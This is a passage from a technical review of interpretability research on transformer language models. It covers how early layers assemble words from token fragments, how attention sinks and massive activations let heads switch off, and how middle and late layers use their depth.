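where k_n contains the input weights of neuron n, v_n contains its output weights, and f is the nonlinear function. This looks like a memory in which k_n describes when to retrieve something and v_n is what the MLP retrieves.

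To test the idea, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", looked for MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, and removed them. Removing these outputs, which came from only about 5% of layers, reduced the share of words that could be recovered from the residual stream from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had almost no effect. This test is somewhat circular, because they removed the vectors that pointed towards the whole word and then checked whether the remaining sum still pointed there.

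A second test avoids the problem by asking for a country's capital when the country's name is split in two. Removing the outputs that resembled the country's name lowered accuracy from 88% to 41%, while removing random outputs lowered it only to 74%. The name-like outputs evidently do more than make the residual stream resemble a word.

Busigin and Pinter conclude that the layer 1 MLP transforms its input continuously and doesn't look up a stored word, because canonicity didn't jump when they scaled the MLP's output. It rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as they increased the scaling factor from 0 to 1, then declined as they increased the factor to 4.

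But this experiment can't rule out a lookup. If the MLP retrieved a finished vector for "table", multiplying that vector by 0.5 would add half of it to the residual stream, and canonicity would still change smoothly. A better test would vary the MLP's input, for example by scaling the signal that attention brings from the first fragment, and check whether the output changes gradually or jumps from one word to another.

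The two positions also differ less than they seem to. Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft", meaning that several vectors combine to form a word and that a word can be stored in more than one layer. The sum above can store word-specific information in its weights and still be a continuous function of x. Some such storage seems unavoidable, because "po" and "or" relate to poverty only when they occur together. It is still unclear how much of a word's representation comes from neurons that respond to few other words.

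### Local attention and the first layer

If early layers assemble words, their attention should concentrate on nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues measured the share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens and found that it is highest in early layers. They also point to a subjoiner head, which attends from one fragment of a word to the earlier ones, at head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model. But a single head is only an illustration, and local attention has many other uses, such as recognising a noun after an article.

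Kaplan and colleagues compared two-token words with single-token words in Llama 2-7B. Across 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and this attention then fell by up to about 90%. Single-token words attended less to the token before them in the early layers, but more in later ones. Early layers therefore behave differently depending on whether the current token completes a split word.

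Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, and they write that the first MLP in Pythia depends only on the current token. This is true of the MLP but not of the whole layer. Pythia runs both sublayers on the same input, so its first layer computes

h(1) = h(0) + a(h(0)) + m(h(0)).

At each position, h(0) contains only that token's embedding. The MLP processes each position separately, but the attention sublayer also draws on other positions. In models that run attention first, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2-7B, even the first MLP therefore receives information from earlier tokens.

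Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, show that this first attention sublayer can already help to assemble words. They analysed it in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, using only the weights and no input text. GPT-2 adds a learned vector p for a token's position to its embedding e. Leaving out normalization, the attention score between the current position i and an earlier position j is

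(e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ + b (e_j + p_j)ᵀ,

where W combines the query and key matrices and b comes from the query's bias. Multiplying this out gives six terms, which separate the effects of the tokens from the effects of their positions.

The term e_i W e_jᵀ measures how strongly one token attracts attention from another, regardless of their positions. For the token "iens", head 7 gives its two highest scores, out of 50,257 possible tokens, to "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", it favours "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Across the vocabulary, this term separates common token pairs from others with an average AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The position-only terms add a preference for nearby tokens. Together, the token and position terms direct head 7 to nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word or name.

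Kamoda and colleagues compared their predictions with real text. Attention in head 7 followed the predicted preference for nearby tokens, but in head 1 tokens mostly attended to themselves because the head's token term favours identical tokens. The analysis covers only one layer and doesn't explain how the model reduces attention to nearby tokens for single-token words, which don't need assembling.

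In Llama 2-7B, copying layer 0's attention output from one split word to another had no effect on the assembled word. Layer 0's attention could combine the fragments, but later layers apparently don't depend on it doing so. Layer 0's role in word assembly therefore seems to differ between models.

### How many layers the assembly takes

Llama 2-7B needs more layers to assemble words with more tokens. Busigin and Pinter copied the whole residual stream at the last token from successful to failed splits and found the first layer where this closed 80% of the gap. This was layer 2 for two-token words and layer 5 for three-token words. Each additional token then took less than one extra layer, and six-token words reached the threshold at layer 6.

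Intermediate fragments pass on information from the first. In five-token words, each intermediate position matters for two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each position to the right. This resembles the tree model's search, in which each layer continues from where the previous one stopped, except that here information can take several routes at once. Corrupting all the intermediate positions together lowered canonicity by up to 21%, about 1.6 times the sum of the separate drops, so the positions can partly replace each other.

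The differences between models are larger. Busigin and Pinter found attention and MLPs working together in this way in all twelve models that they tested, but at depths that varied with how the models encode position. GPT-2's learned absolute encoding assigns a vector to each position number. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, rotates the queries and keys so that the distance between two positions directly affects how well they match. ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. This table gives the first layer at which copying the residual stream closed at least 80% of the gap:

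| Positional encoding | Models | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6, including Llama 2-7B | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1, BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5, including GPT-2 XL | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter summarise the difference as one to five layers for rotary models and five to ten for models with learned positions. They suggest, but haven't tested, that a head with rotary encoding can select the previous token precisely at layer 1, while models with learned positions first have to compute which positions are adjacent. Kamoda and colleagues' results complicate this explanation, because the first layer of GPT-2 small already favours nearby tokens. Perhaps a general preference for nearby tokens isn't precise enough to select the previous one, or the larger GPT-2 models work differently.

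The pattern is fairly convincing. GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B share their training data and tokenizer, but GPT-J uses rotary encoding and reaches the threshold for two-token words at layer 1, while GPT-Neo uses learned positions and reaches it at layer 5. They also differ in size, but size alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since OPT-6.7B, which uses learned positions and is slightly larger than GPT-J, doesn't reach the threshold until layer 10. Training otherwise identical models with different encodings would be a stronger test than comparing existing models. BLOOM doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because its encoding depends directly on distance but it reaches the threshold for four-token words as late as GPT-2 XL.

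### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes receives an English word roughly letter by letter. If the tokenizer determines how many layers assembly takes, such a model should need more of them. *Byte Language Models* (2026) examines attention in a plain byte-level transformer while it copies text made of several English words. In the model's intermediate layers, attention concentrates on a few positions in the original text and returns to the same position for several consecutive bytes. The model seems to gather local information at these positions without a tokenizer marking where words begin or end. However, the attention pattern shows where the model reads the gathered information, and the gathering could have happened in earlier layers.

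Some byte-level models shorten the sequence as they process it. *MrT5* (2024) adds a gate after an early layer of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input, and only the positions the gate keeps continue to later layers. The gate sits early partly because moving it deeper improves performance only slightly. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), diagnostic tasks show that the remaining positions take in relevant information from their context. This suggests that a few layers can gather enough local information for the rest of the model to work with fewer positions. But MrT5 is trained with the gate in place, which may make its early layers gather information sooner than those of an ordinary byte-level model.

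Other designs use separate layers to assemble words. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) describes a model with a character-level encoder, a word-level main part and a character-level decoder that turns word representations back into text. The decoder needs capacity too. In an experiment that divided eight layers between the encoder and the decoder, an even split gave the best word accuracy, but byte accuracy was higher with a larger decoder.

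Compressing letters into words early also appears to make the letters harder to use later. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, found that hierarchical models were consistently worse at manipulating characters than models that work with bytes throughout. They traced the advantage of the pure byte-level models mainly to byte-level attention.

None of these byte-level results gives a depth that can be compared with the numbers for Llama 2-7B. The best evidence that tokenization affects depth comes from artificial splits, since the same model needs more layers to assemble the same kind of word when it is split into more tokens. Positional encoding also affects how many layers this takes, so the tokenizer alone doesn't determine the number.

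### What small models have to assemble

Of the two small models, only the tree model does anything like assembling words. Its layer 0 brings an edge's two nodes together at one position, much as attention in a language model carries "po" to the position of "or". The two nodes are the complete edge, but a language model still has to connect "po" and "or" to the meaning of "poor", and it has to learn such connections separately for tens of thousands of words.

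A single-task model that receives numbers as digits is an intermediate case. It may need to combine "5" and "7" into 57, but place value gives it one rule for all numbers, so it doesn't need to store a meaning for each pair of digits. It may not even need to form the whole number, since addition can proceed digit by digit. A small model would therefore need to do what a language model's early layers do only if its input were split into fragments that form units whose meanings it can't work out from the parts.

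## Attention sinks: how heads are switched off

The heads that join "po" to "or" have nothing to join at most positions, because most common words are a single token. Their attention weights must still sum to 1, so they have to attend to something. If it could not be switched off, a head that helps with one token in ten would add an irrelevant average of earlier tokens to the residual stream at the other nine.

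Pretrained language models switch off heads using an attention sink, a token that takes most of a head's attention but contributes little to its output. The sink is usually the first token of the text. Many models reserve a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token for this position, but almost any token can become a sink if it comes first.

### How a sink works

If s(i,j) is a head's score for the query at position i and the key at position j, its attention weights are:

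A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σ_k exp(s(i,k))

To switch off, a head needs one token that scores higher than the rest and has a value vector close to zero. It can't switch off by matching all tokens badly, because lowering every attention score by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged.

Suppose the text so far consists of BOS, "the" and "cat", and the value vectors are single numbers: 0.01 for BOS, 2 for "the" and 4 for "cat". The head's output, before multiplication by W_O, depends on the scores like this:

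| Scores (BOS, the, cat) | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.003 |
| −10, −10, −10 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.003 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.995, 0.0025, 0.0025 | 0.025 |

A high score alone isn't enough. If the value at BOS were 3, the output in the last row would be about 3.

The sink's score also has to exceed the others by more in longer texts. If the sink scores g higher than n other tokens, which all score the same, its weight is e^g / (e^g + n). A gap of 6 gives the sink 99.5% of the attention when there are two other tokens, but only 29% when there are a thousand. With a thousand, the gap would have to be about 11.5 to keep 99% on the sink.

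A head needs an attention sink only if it has to switch on at some positions and off at others. Training can shrink the output matrix of a head that is never useful, and a head that is useful at every position never has to switch off.

### Small models form sinks too

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained small transformers on Bigram-Backcopy, a task that needs attention only some of the time. Each sequence starts with BOS and continues with characters from a vocabulary of 64. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from a collection of Shakespeare's writing. But after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "h" followed by "e" leads to another "h".

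A model with one layer and one head learned to divide this work between the head and the MLP. At triggers, the head attends to the previous character. At all other characters, it attends mostly to BOS, which has the smallest value vector in the sequence. Guo and colleagues call this head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere. When they set the MLP's output to zero, predictions after ordinary characters became almost random, while copying remained much better than chance. Setting the head's output to zero ruined the copying but left the other predictions unaffected.

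So a sink can form in a single-layer model trained on one task. Its formation depends more on whether the task sometimes leaves a head with nothing useful to add than on whether the model learned from broad text.

Guo and colleagues attribute the sink to a feedback loop. Once the MLP predicts ordinary characters well, anything the head adds there disturbs the prediction. Training therefore moves attention towards the token whose value vector disturbs the prediction least. As that token receives more attention, its value vector affects the prediction more, so training shrinks the vector further.

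The first half of the loop can be described using α, the gap between the sink's score and the others. When α is large, the attention that leaks to other tokens is proportional to e^(−α). The MLP's prediction is already at the minimum of the loss, so the small disturbance from this leak raises the loss in proportion to its square, e^(−2α). Gradient descent then increases α at a rate dα/dt = c·e^(−2α). As a result, α keeps growing, but ever more slowly, like ½ log t.

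The analysis doesn't fully explain why trained models develop strong sinks. In the simplified model, a weak sink can work just as well, because its value vector can cancel the remaining contribution from other tokens. But this cancellation depends on the analysis treating the mix of earlier characters as fixed. In real sequences the mix varies, so a constant vector couldn't cancel the contribution reliably, which is presumably why training produces strong sinks.

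ReLU turns negative scores into weights of exactly zero, so a head can switch off without a sink. When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, the sink did not form, and the model still reached near-optimal predictions on both parts of the task after 200 training steps. They also cite work by Gu and colleagues, who prevented sinks in language models of up to one billion parameters by replacing softmax with sigmoid, another function whose weights need not sum to 1.

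### A proof that some tasks require a sink

These experiments don't show whether a softmax model could have learned the task without a sink. Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a softmax model cannot learn a related task without one. In that task, each sequence contains BOS, one trigger and other tokens that carry random content. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all tokens so far except BOS, and everywhere else it has to output zero.

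For a single attention layer, the theorem holds for any tolerances ε and δ, however small. If the model's worst-case error is low enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, BOS receives at least 1 − ε of the attention at every position other than the trigger.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head gives noticeable weight to a content token at a position where it should output zero. The value matrix must then map that token to nearly zero. Because content varies continuously, it must also map many similar tokens to nearly zero, including pairs that clearly differ from each other. The correct average at a trigger depends on which token of such a pair came before it, but the head's output is nearly the same for either, so the head fails at the trigger.

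The assumptions are fairly strong. Every token carries a mark that identifies it as BOS, trigger or ordinary. BOS has no content of its own, and the content of the other tokens is drawn independently from a continuous distribution. The model has only attention layers, with one head each. The proof doesn't rule out that in a full transformer, the head could write an unwanted average and an MLP could erase it. The theorem is also much weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees a sink only in at least one layer, at one or more positions.

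Ran-Milo's experiments, on sequences of 16 tokens, agree with the theory. Single-layer softmax models put almost all attention on BOS when idle, while ReLU models solved the task without a sink. In a softmax model with two layers and two heads per layer, every head formed a sink. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, at least one head gave BOS almost no attention.

For modular addition, this reasoning predicts no sink at the equals sign, because every question requires the heads there. Neither paper studies modular addition, so this is an inference, but it is consistent with the adding model, whose heads give almost no attention to the equals sign. As the only constant token, the equals sign would be the natural sink. A direct test would add a BOS token and a second type of question that doesn't require the heads, then check whether a sink appears.

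The prediction for the tree model is less clear. The head in layer 5 may need an idle state on short paths, or it may stay active because it helps apply the rule about childless nodes.

### Dormant heads in language models

Many heads in language models are useful only in certain texts. Guo and colleagues found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B attends to varied tokens in computer code from GitHub but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero made predictions on the code significantly worse but hardly changed those on Wikipedia. Barbero and colleagues, cited by Ran-Milo, describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token.

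Heads that often attend to a sink should be relatively safe to remove. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by removing the components that give the most attention to BOS. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 0.648 to 0.641 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.649 to 0.643 in Qwen3-4B. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error that roughly corresponds to the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, worsened more. The heads therefore do some work that multiple-choice tests don't detect, as expected if they are dormant in most texts but not all.

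### Massive activations

In many language models, the residual stream at the sink token also contains a few very large numbers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a number a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2-7B, the largest activation is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. The massive activations appear at only two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first period or line break, so a text contains at most four of them at any one layer.

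One or two early MLPs usually write these values, and a few late sublayers cancel them by adding nearly the same values with the opposite sign. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, identified the sublayers responsible. With layers counted from 0, their results are:

| Model | Number of layers | MLPs that write the values | Layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
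| Llama 2-7B | 32 | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 2-13B | 40 | 3 | 38, 39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3, 4 | 26, 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 6 | 34, 35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 6 | 39 |

The massive values stay nearly unchanged in the residual stream through the layers in between, because those layers' contributions to the affected coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

An MLP in Llama 2-7B can produce such large numbers because it multiplies two linear functions of its input. At the affected coordinates, both functions respond to nearly the same direction s, so the output is roughly λ(s·h)², where h is the normalized input and λ is very large. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in each model, a single fixed coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether massive activations appear. The two accounts would agree if s lay mostly along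 that coordinate.

The first token matches s so reliably because it can attend only to itself. Early attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of Llama 2-7B's 32,000 tokens in first position, 99.65% of them developed massive activations. Periods and line breaks can develop them later in a text because they attend strongly to themselves in early layers, much as the first token does.

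Normalization then turns the massive values into a nearly constant signal. Apart from learned scaling factors, Llama 2-7B rescales the residual stream to a length of √4096 = 64 before each sublayer. At their averages of 2,557 and −1,507, the two massive values become about 55 and −33, while an ordinary value of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.004. Almost nothing remains of the token's own content, so its key is nearly the same in every text, and a head can learn to find it.

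A head that attends to this token still receives a contribution from it. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that this contribution is nearly identical at every position, so it acts like a constant added to the head's output. This is compatible with the small value vectors that Guo and colleagues measured, since later layers can adjust to a small constant.

Massive activations can also distort measurements of what middle layers do. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) study the tendency of a text's vectors to appear less varied in middle layers, which they interpret as compression. If the first token's vector has squared length M and the squared lengths of all the others add up to R, a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. When M is 100 times R, that share is at least 99%. The measured compression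 could come almost entirely from one token, while the vectors for the rest of the text remain as varied as before.

### Sinks without massive activations

Sinks can exist without massive activations. On the Bigram-Backcopy task, Guo and colleagues found sinks in models with one or two layers, but the residual stream at BOS was unusually large only in models with three or more layers. When they trained a three-layer model with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual training algorithm, the sinks remained but the unusually large residual stream disappeared.

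Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same separation at a larger scale by training 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalization. The sink ratio in this table measures how widespread sinks are:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each sublayer (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each sublayer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
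| Replaced by a bounded function of each number | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

They could also remove both phenomena, with little increase in perplexity, by adding a gate that scales a head's output according to the current residual stream. Strong sinks remained when the gates didn't depend on the current text. This is good evidence that sinks serve to switch heads off, because models with another way to do this don't develop them.

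Head width also affects attention sinks. The sink ratio was 4.1% in models with 8-dimensional heads and 46.0% in models with 128-dimensional heads. Some small transformers may therefore have weak sinks because their heads are narrow, whatever their task.

GPT-2 small forms its sink differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces it to the learned vector for the first position, which the layer 0 MLP amplifies at a few coordinates. A constant term in the queries of later heads matches those coordinates. In layers 3 to 10, tokens in the second half of a text gave 56.3% of their attention to the first position on average. This share fell to 1.7% when the researchers replaced the first position's vector with the second's, but hardly changed when they erased the first token's embedding. Skipping every MLP only halved the share, to 28.3%.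 Many other models lack the constant term or the learned position vectors and still form sinks, so they must use other mechanisms.

### Does deleting an early layer remove the sink?

Lad and colleagues treat severe damage from deleting early layers as a sign of detokenization, the assembly of tokens into words. In Llama 2-7B, however, layer 1 does much of this assembly and also writes the massive activations. Deleting the layer removes both, so we can't tell from the damage alone how much the model depends on assembling words.

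In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the layer 0 MLP's output at BOS and left the rest of the layer intact. Normally, 85% to 100% of heads in the layers with sinks give BOS at least 30% of their attention on average. After the removal, no head did at any depth. Deleting all of layer 0 would also remove that MLP output, so it should remove the sink too. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, several layers write massive activations, and removing one layer's contribution had only a partial effect.

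Removing massive activations can severely impair a model. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in Llama 2-7B, at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on several benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of typical activations to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages kept accuracy at 68.94%, so their exact values carry hardly any information about the text. Zeroing them lowers accuracy because later layers depend on a fixed value, as with the constant in the adding model.

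"Super weights" are individual weights that produce lasting activation outliers. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that removing one can raise perplexity by several orders of magnitude. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports catastrophic damage in all five models tested with previously published super-weight positions. A few weights can hardly store which fragments form which words, so the damage probably comes from the missing outliers.

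The explanation doesn't work for every model. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zeroing experiment on a wider range of models. This table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama 2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
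| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear property that separates the sensitive models from the others, although the damage tends to be greater where the values rise abruptly, stay constant and then fall abruptly. In some of the other models, the values build up over many layers, so later layers may restore part of what the experiment removes. The small effect in GPT-2 therefore doesn't prove that the model can work without a sink, but it gives little reason to attribute the damage from deleting an early layer of GPT-2 to the sink.

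Early layers may also matter because so many later layers depend on them. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) argues that deleting an early layer should therefore do much more harm than deleting a late one. This would be true even of a model without sinks or split words. On this account, importance should decline fairly gradually with depth, but Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other barely affected performance.

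To separate these explanations for Llama 2-7B, a researcher could delete layer 1, write the average massive activations back into the residual stream at the tokens where they usually appear, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. The massive activations would account for the performance that returns, and the remaining loss would give a better estimate of how much the model needs the layer for everything else, including word assembly.

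## Middle and late layers: building features and sharpening the prediction

A model that has joined "spr" and "ing" into "spring" still has to determine whether the word refers to a season, a metal coil or a source of water. Lad and colleagues assign this kind of work to the middle layers. They tested the idea with a linear probe on the Word-in-Context dataset, which pairs sentences that share a word. The probe predicts from the residual stream whether the word means the same thing in both sentences, which it would not in "The spring broke" and "The spring dried up". In all their models, the probe's accuracy rose gradually over the early layers, peaked around the middle and then declined.

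At the depth where this probe works best, the logit lens shows hardly any prediction. Its distribution still has high entropy, which means that the probability is spread over many tokens. Entropy is

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the probability of token i. It is 0 bits when one token has all the probability, and just under 15 bits when all of Llama 2-7B's 32,000 tokens are equally likely. The meaning of a word therefore seems to be available before the model has settled on the next one. The model may already have candidates that the logit lens misses, however.

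Lad and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the final one, which is zero when the two are identical. According to their discussion of the stage after feature building, the divergence starts to fall only around the middle of the model. They also wrote in their 2024 text that the feature-building layers make very little progress towards a prediction. Their 2025 text describes the divergence in these layers as "low", but this is probably a slip, since a low divergence would mean the prediction was nearly finished. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that the divergence also starts to fall around the middle of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B.

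Translations provide another sign that middle layers represent meaning. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared how the language model OLMo-3-7B represents English sentences and their Polish translations. They checked whether sentences with similar vectors in one language also have similar vectors in the other, and found the best agreement in the middle layers. They then subtracted from each layer's vector the part that a linear map could predict from the previous layer's vector. In most layers, the remainder agreed better across languages than the full vector did. What a layer adds therefore seems to be less language-specific than what it receives.

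*Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises work by Emily Cheng and colleagues on intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which a set of vectors varies. In models with 4,096 numbers per vector, this dimension is only on the order of ten, and it peaks in the middle layers. The peak is absent in untrained models and in trained models given random text, so it reflects something the models have learned about language. Around the peak, probes recover syntax and meaning better but surface features less well.

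### A change near the middle

Csordás and colleagues measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds to the residual stream while the model processes maths word problems. They divided the length of the layer's contribution by the length of the vector that the layer receives:

‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

This ratio stays fairly constant through the first half of the model and drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rises again only in the last few layers.

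Some decline would be unsurprising, because the residual stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at a right angle to the stream, the ratio at layer l would be about 1/√l, which is 0.22 at layer 20, 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.13 at layer 60. This decline is gradual, so growth of this kind doesn't explain a sharp drop.

The direction of the contributions changes at about the same depth. For much of the first half, they point partly against the residual stream, which suggests that layers remove some of what earlier layers wrote. From the middle on, they point partly along it and strengthen what is already there. Csordás and colleagues note that if a layer erases one feature and writes a new one, only the erasure affects this measure.

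The size of a layer's contribution can also overstate its effect. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that in five of seven open models, neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions. If one layer adds a long vector to the stream and the next subtracts most of it, both contributions are large but the stream barely changes. Some of the large contributions in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B could cancel in this way.

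A layer that contributes little may still be necessary. In Llama 3.1 70B, late layers matter about as much as early ones for the token the model is about to predict, but they have very little effect on its predictions at later positions. The drop in contribution therefore more likely reflects a change in what the layers do than a lack of useful work. Layers in the first half build features that other positions can use, while layers in the second half mostly refine the prediction at their own position.

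### Do harder problems use more layers?

In the tree-search model, each climbing step needs the result of the previous one, so later steps take place in later layers. If language models solved multi-step problems in the same way, problems with more steps should use more of their depth. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score:

d = Σ_l l·e_l / Σ_l e_l

Here e_l measures how strongly layer l's processing of the text so far affects later layers' computations at the positions that follow. The score is the average layer number weighted by e_l, so it rises when late layers matter more.

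They calculated the score on two datasets, using 20 random examples at each level. MATH contains mathematics problems graded by difficulty. MQuAKE contains questions that require a chain of facts, such as finding an author's country of birth and then that country's capital. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of the MATH problems or with the number of facts in the MQuAKE chains.

In a second test, on single prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers replaced the residual stream at one token with an uninformative average, layer by layer, to find how far into the model the output still depended on that token. This test would clearly reveal a search like the tree model's, because the output would depend on some edges through more layers than others. In an arithmetic problem, however, all tokens, including those for later steps, remained about equally important until the middle of the model.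 The result for a question with two linked facts was less clear, but the second half of the model again contributed little.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that Qwen 2.5 14B spreads the same kind of computation as the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B over more layers. They trained linear maps to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's, one map for every pair of layers. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. For example, a layer a quarter of the way through the small model best predicts a layer about a quarter of the way through the large one.

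The maps don't rule out some new computation, though. Their prediction error was measured relative to the length of the whole vector, so a new feature that takes up a small part of the vector would hardly affect it. Spreading a computation over many layers also doesn't mean that its steps are independent. Doshi and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on artificial languages for which they knew the best prediction method and how many successive steps it takes. When the transformers had more layers than the method has steps, they spread the computation over all the layers, even though each step uses the results of earlier ones.

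There are several reasons why these findings needn't conflict with the tree-search model:

- A language model can write out the steps of a mathematics problem, while the tree model has to finish most of its search before it writes anything.
- The depth score measures effects on later positions, while the tree model does most of its climbing at a single position. The score could miss such a search. The replacement test could detect it, but the evidence from that test comes from a few prompts.
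- A MATH problem can be difficult because it requires an unfamiliar idea, not because it has many steps. The number of facts in a MQuAKE chain is a better measure of steps, but a model that guesses or has memorised the combined fact doesn't need to follow the chain.

Training also seems to matter. When Csordás and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on generated mathematics problems, later computation steps used more depth. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on such problems didn't have this effect for most of the examples they examined. A transformer can learn to place successive steps in successive layers, but pretraining on broad text may not teach it this. The evidence is too limited to conclude that language models never do this within a single pass.

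### When the next token becomes readable

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* appears to reach the opposite conclusion, since it describes a "complexity-driven" use of depth. But it measures something else. Using the tuned lens, it records the layer at which the token that the model eventually predicts first becomes the top candidate. The averages for two 32-layer models are approximately:

| Token that the model predicts | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
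|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | layer 5 | layer 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | layer 20 | layer 20 |
| Fact that fits in one token | layer 15 | layer 20 |
| First token of a longer fact | layer 25 | layer 25 |

The later tokens of a fact appear in much earlier layers than the first token. For three-token facts in Pythia-6.9B, the first token appears at layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. For example, "City" is easy to predict once the text contains "New York".

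A token that appears early may still need many layers of computation. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top candidate is one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replace about 80% of these early candidates. If an early layer favoured "the" regardless of the text, "the" would appear early whenever it turned out to be right, even if the model needed twenty more layers to rule out the alternatives. The paper reports similar results when it uses the last layer at which a token reaches a given rank, but this measure has the same problem, since a token that an early layer guesses by luck may remain the top candidate in every later layer.

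The tuned lens might exaggerate the preference for frequent tokens, because its training text contains so many of them. To test this, the researchers trained a lens that learned a thousand times less from the most frequent token. That token still dominated the early readings, so the preference probably comes from the model.

A language model answers a multiple-choice question in two steps. In roughly the first half of its layers, the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, become the top candidates, and the model chooses between them in later layers. The researchers tested this by copying the residual stream from a question about sentiment, which calls for "positive" or "negative", into a question that calls for a letter. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they copied it at a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". Copying at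 the very end has to produce the sentiment question's answer because it replaces the whole prediction, so the useful evidence is the depth at which the switch happens. The tuned lens located the switch at about the same depth.

These results are compatible with the depth score. A pretrained language model runs all its layers for every token, and easy tokens can become readable in early layers even if the model doesn't build on more intermediate results for harder problems.

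### Neurons that raise or lower particular tokens

Lad and colleagues look for the turn towards prediction in the weights of MLP neurons. If v_n contains the output weights of neuron n, the vector

x = W_U v_n

gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token, leaving out the final normalization and anything that later layers do with the neuron's output. Two statistics describe the shape of these effects, where μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation:

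skew = mean((x − μ)³) / σ³

kurtosis = mean((x − μ)⁴) / σ⁴

Kurtosis is high when a neuron affects a few tokens far more than the rest. A neuron with high kurtosis is a prediction neuron if its skew is positive, meaning it makes those tokens more likely, and a suppression neuron if its skew is negative, meaning it makes them less likely.

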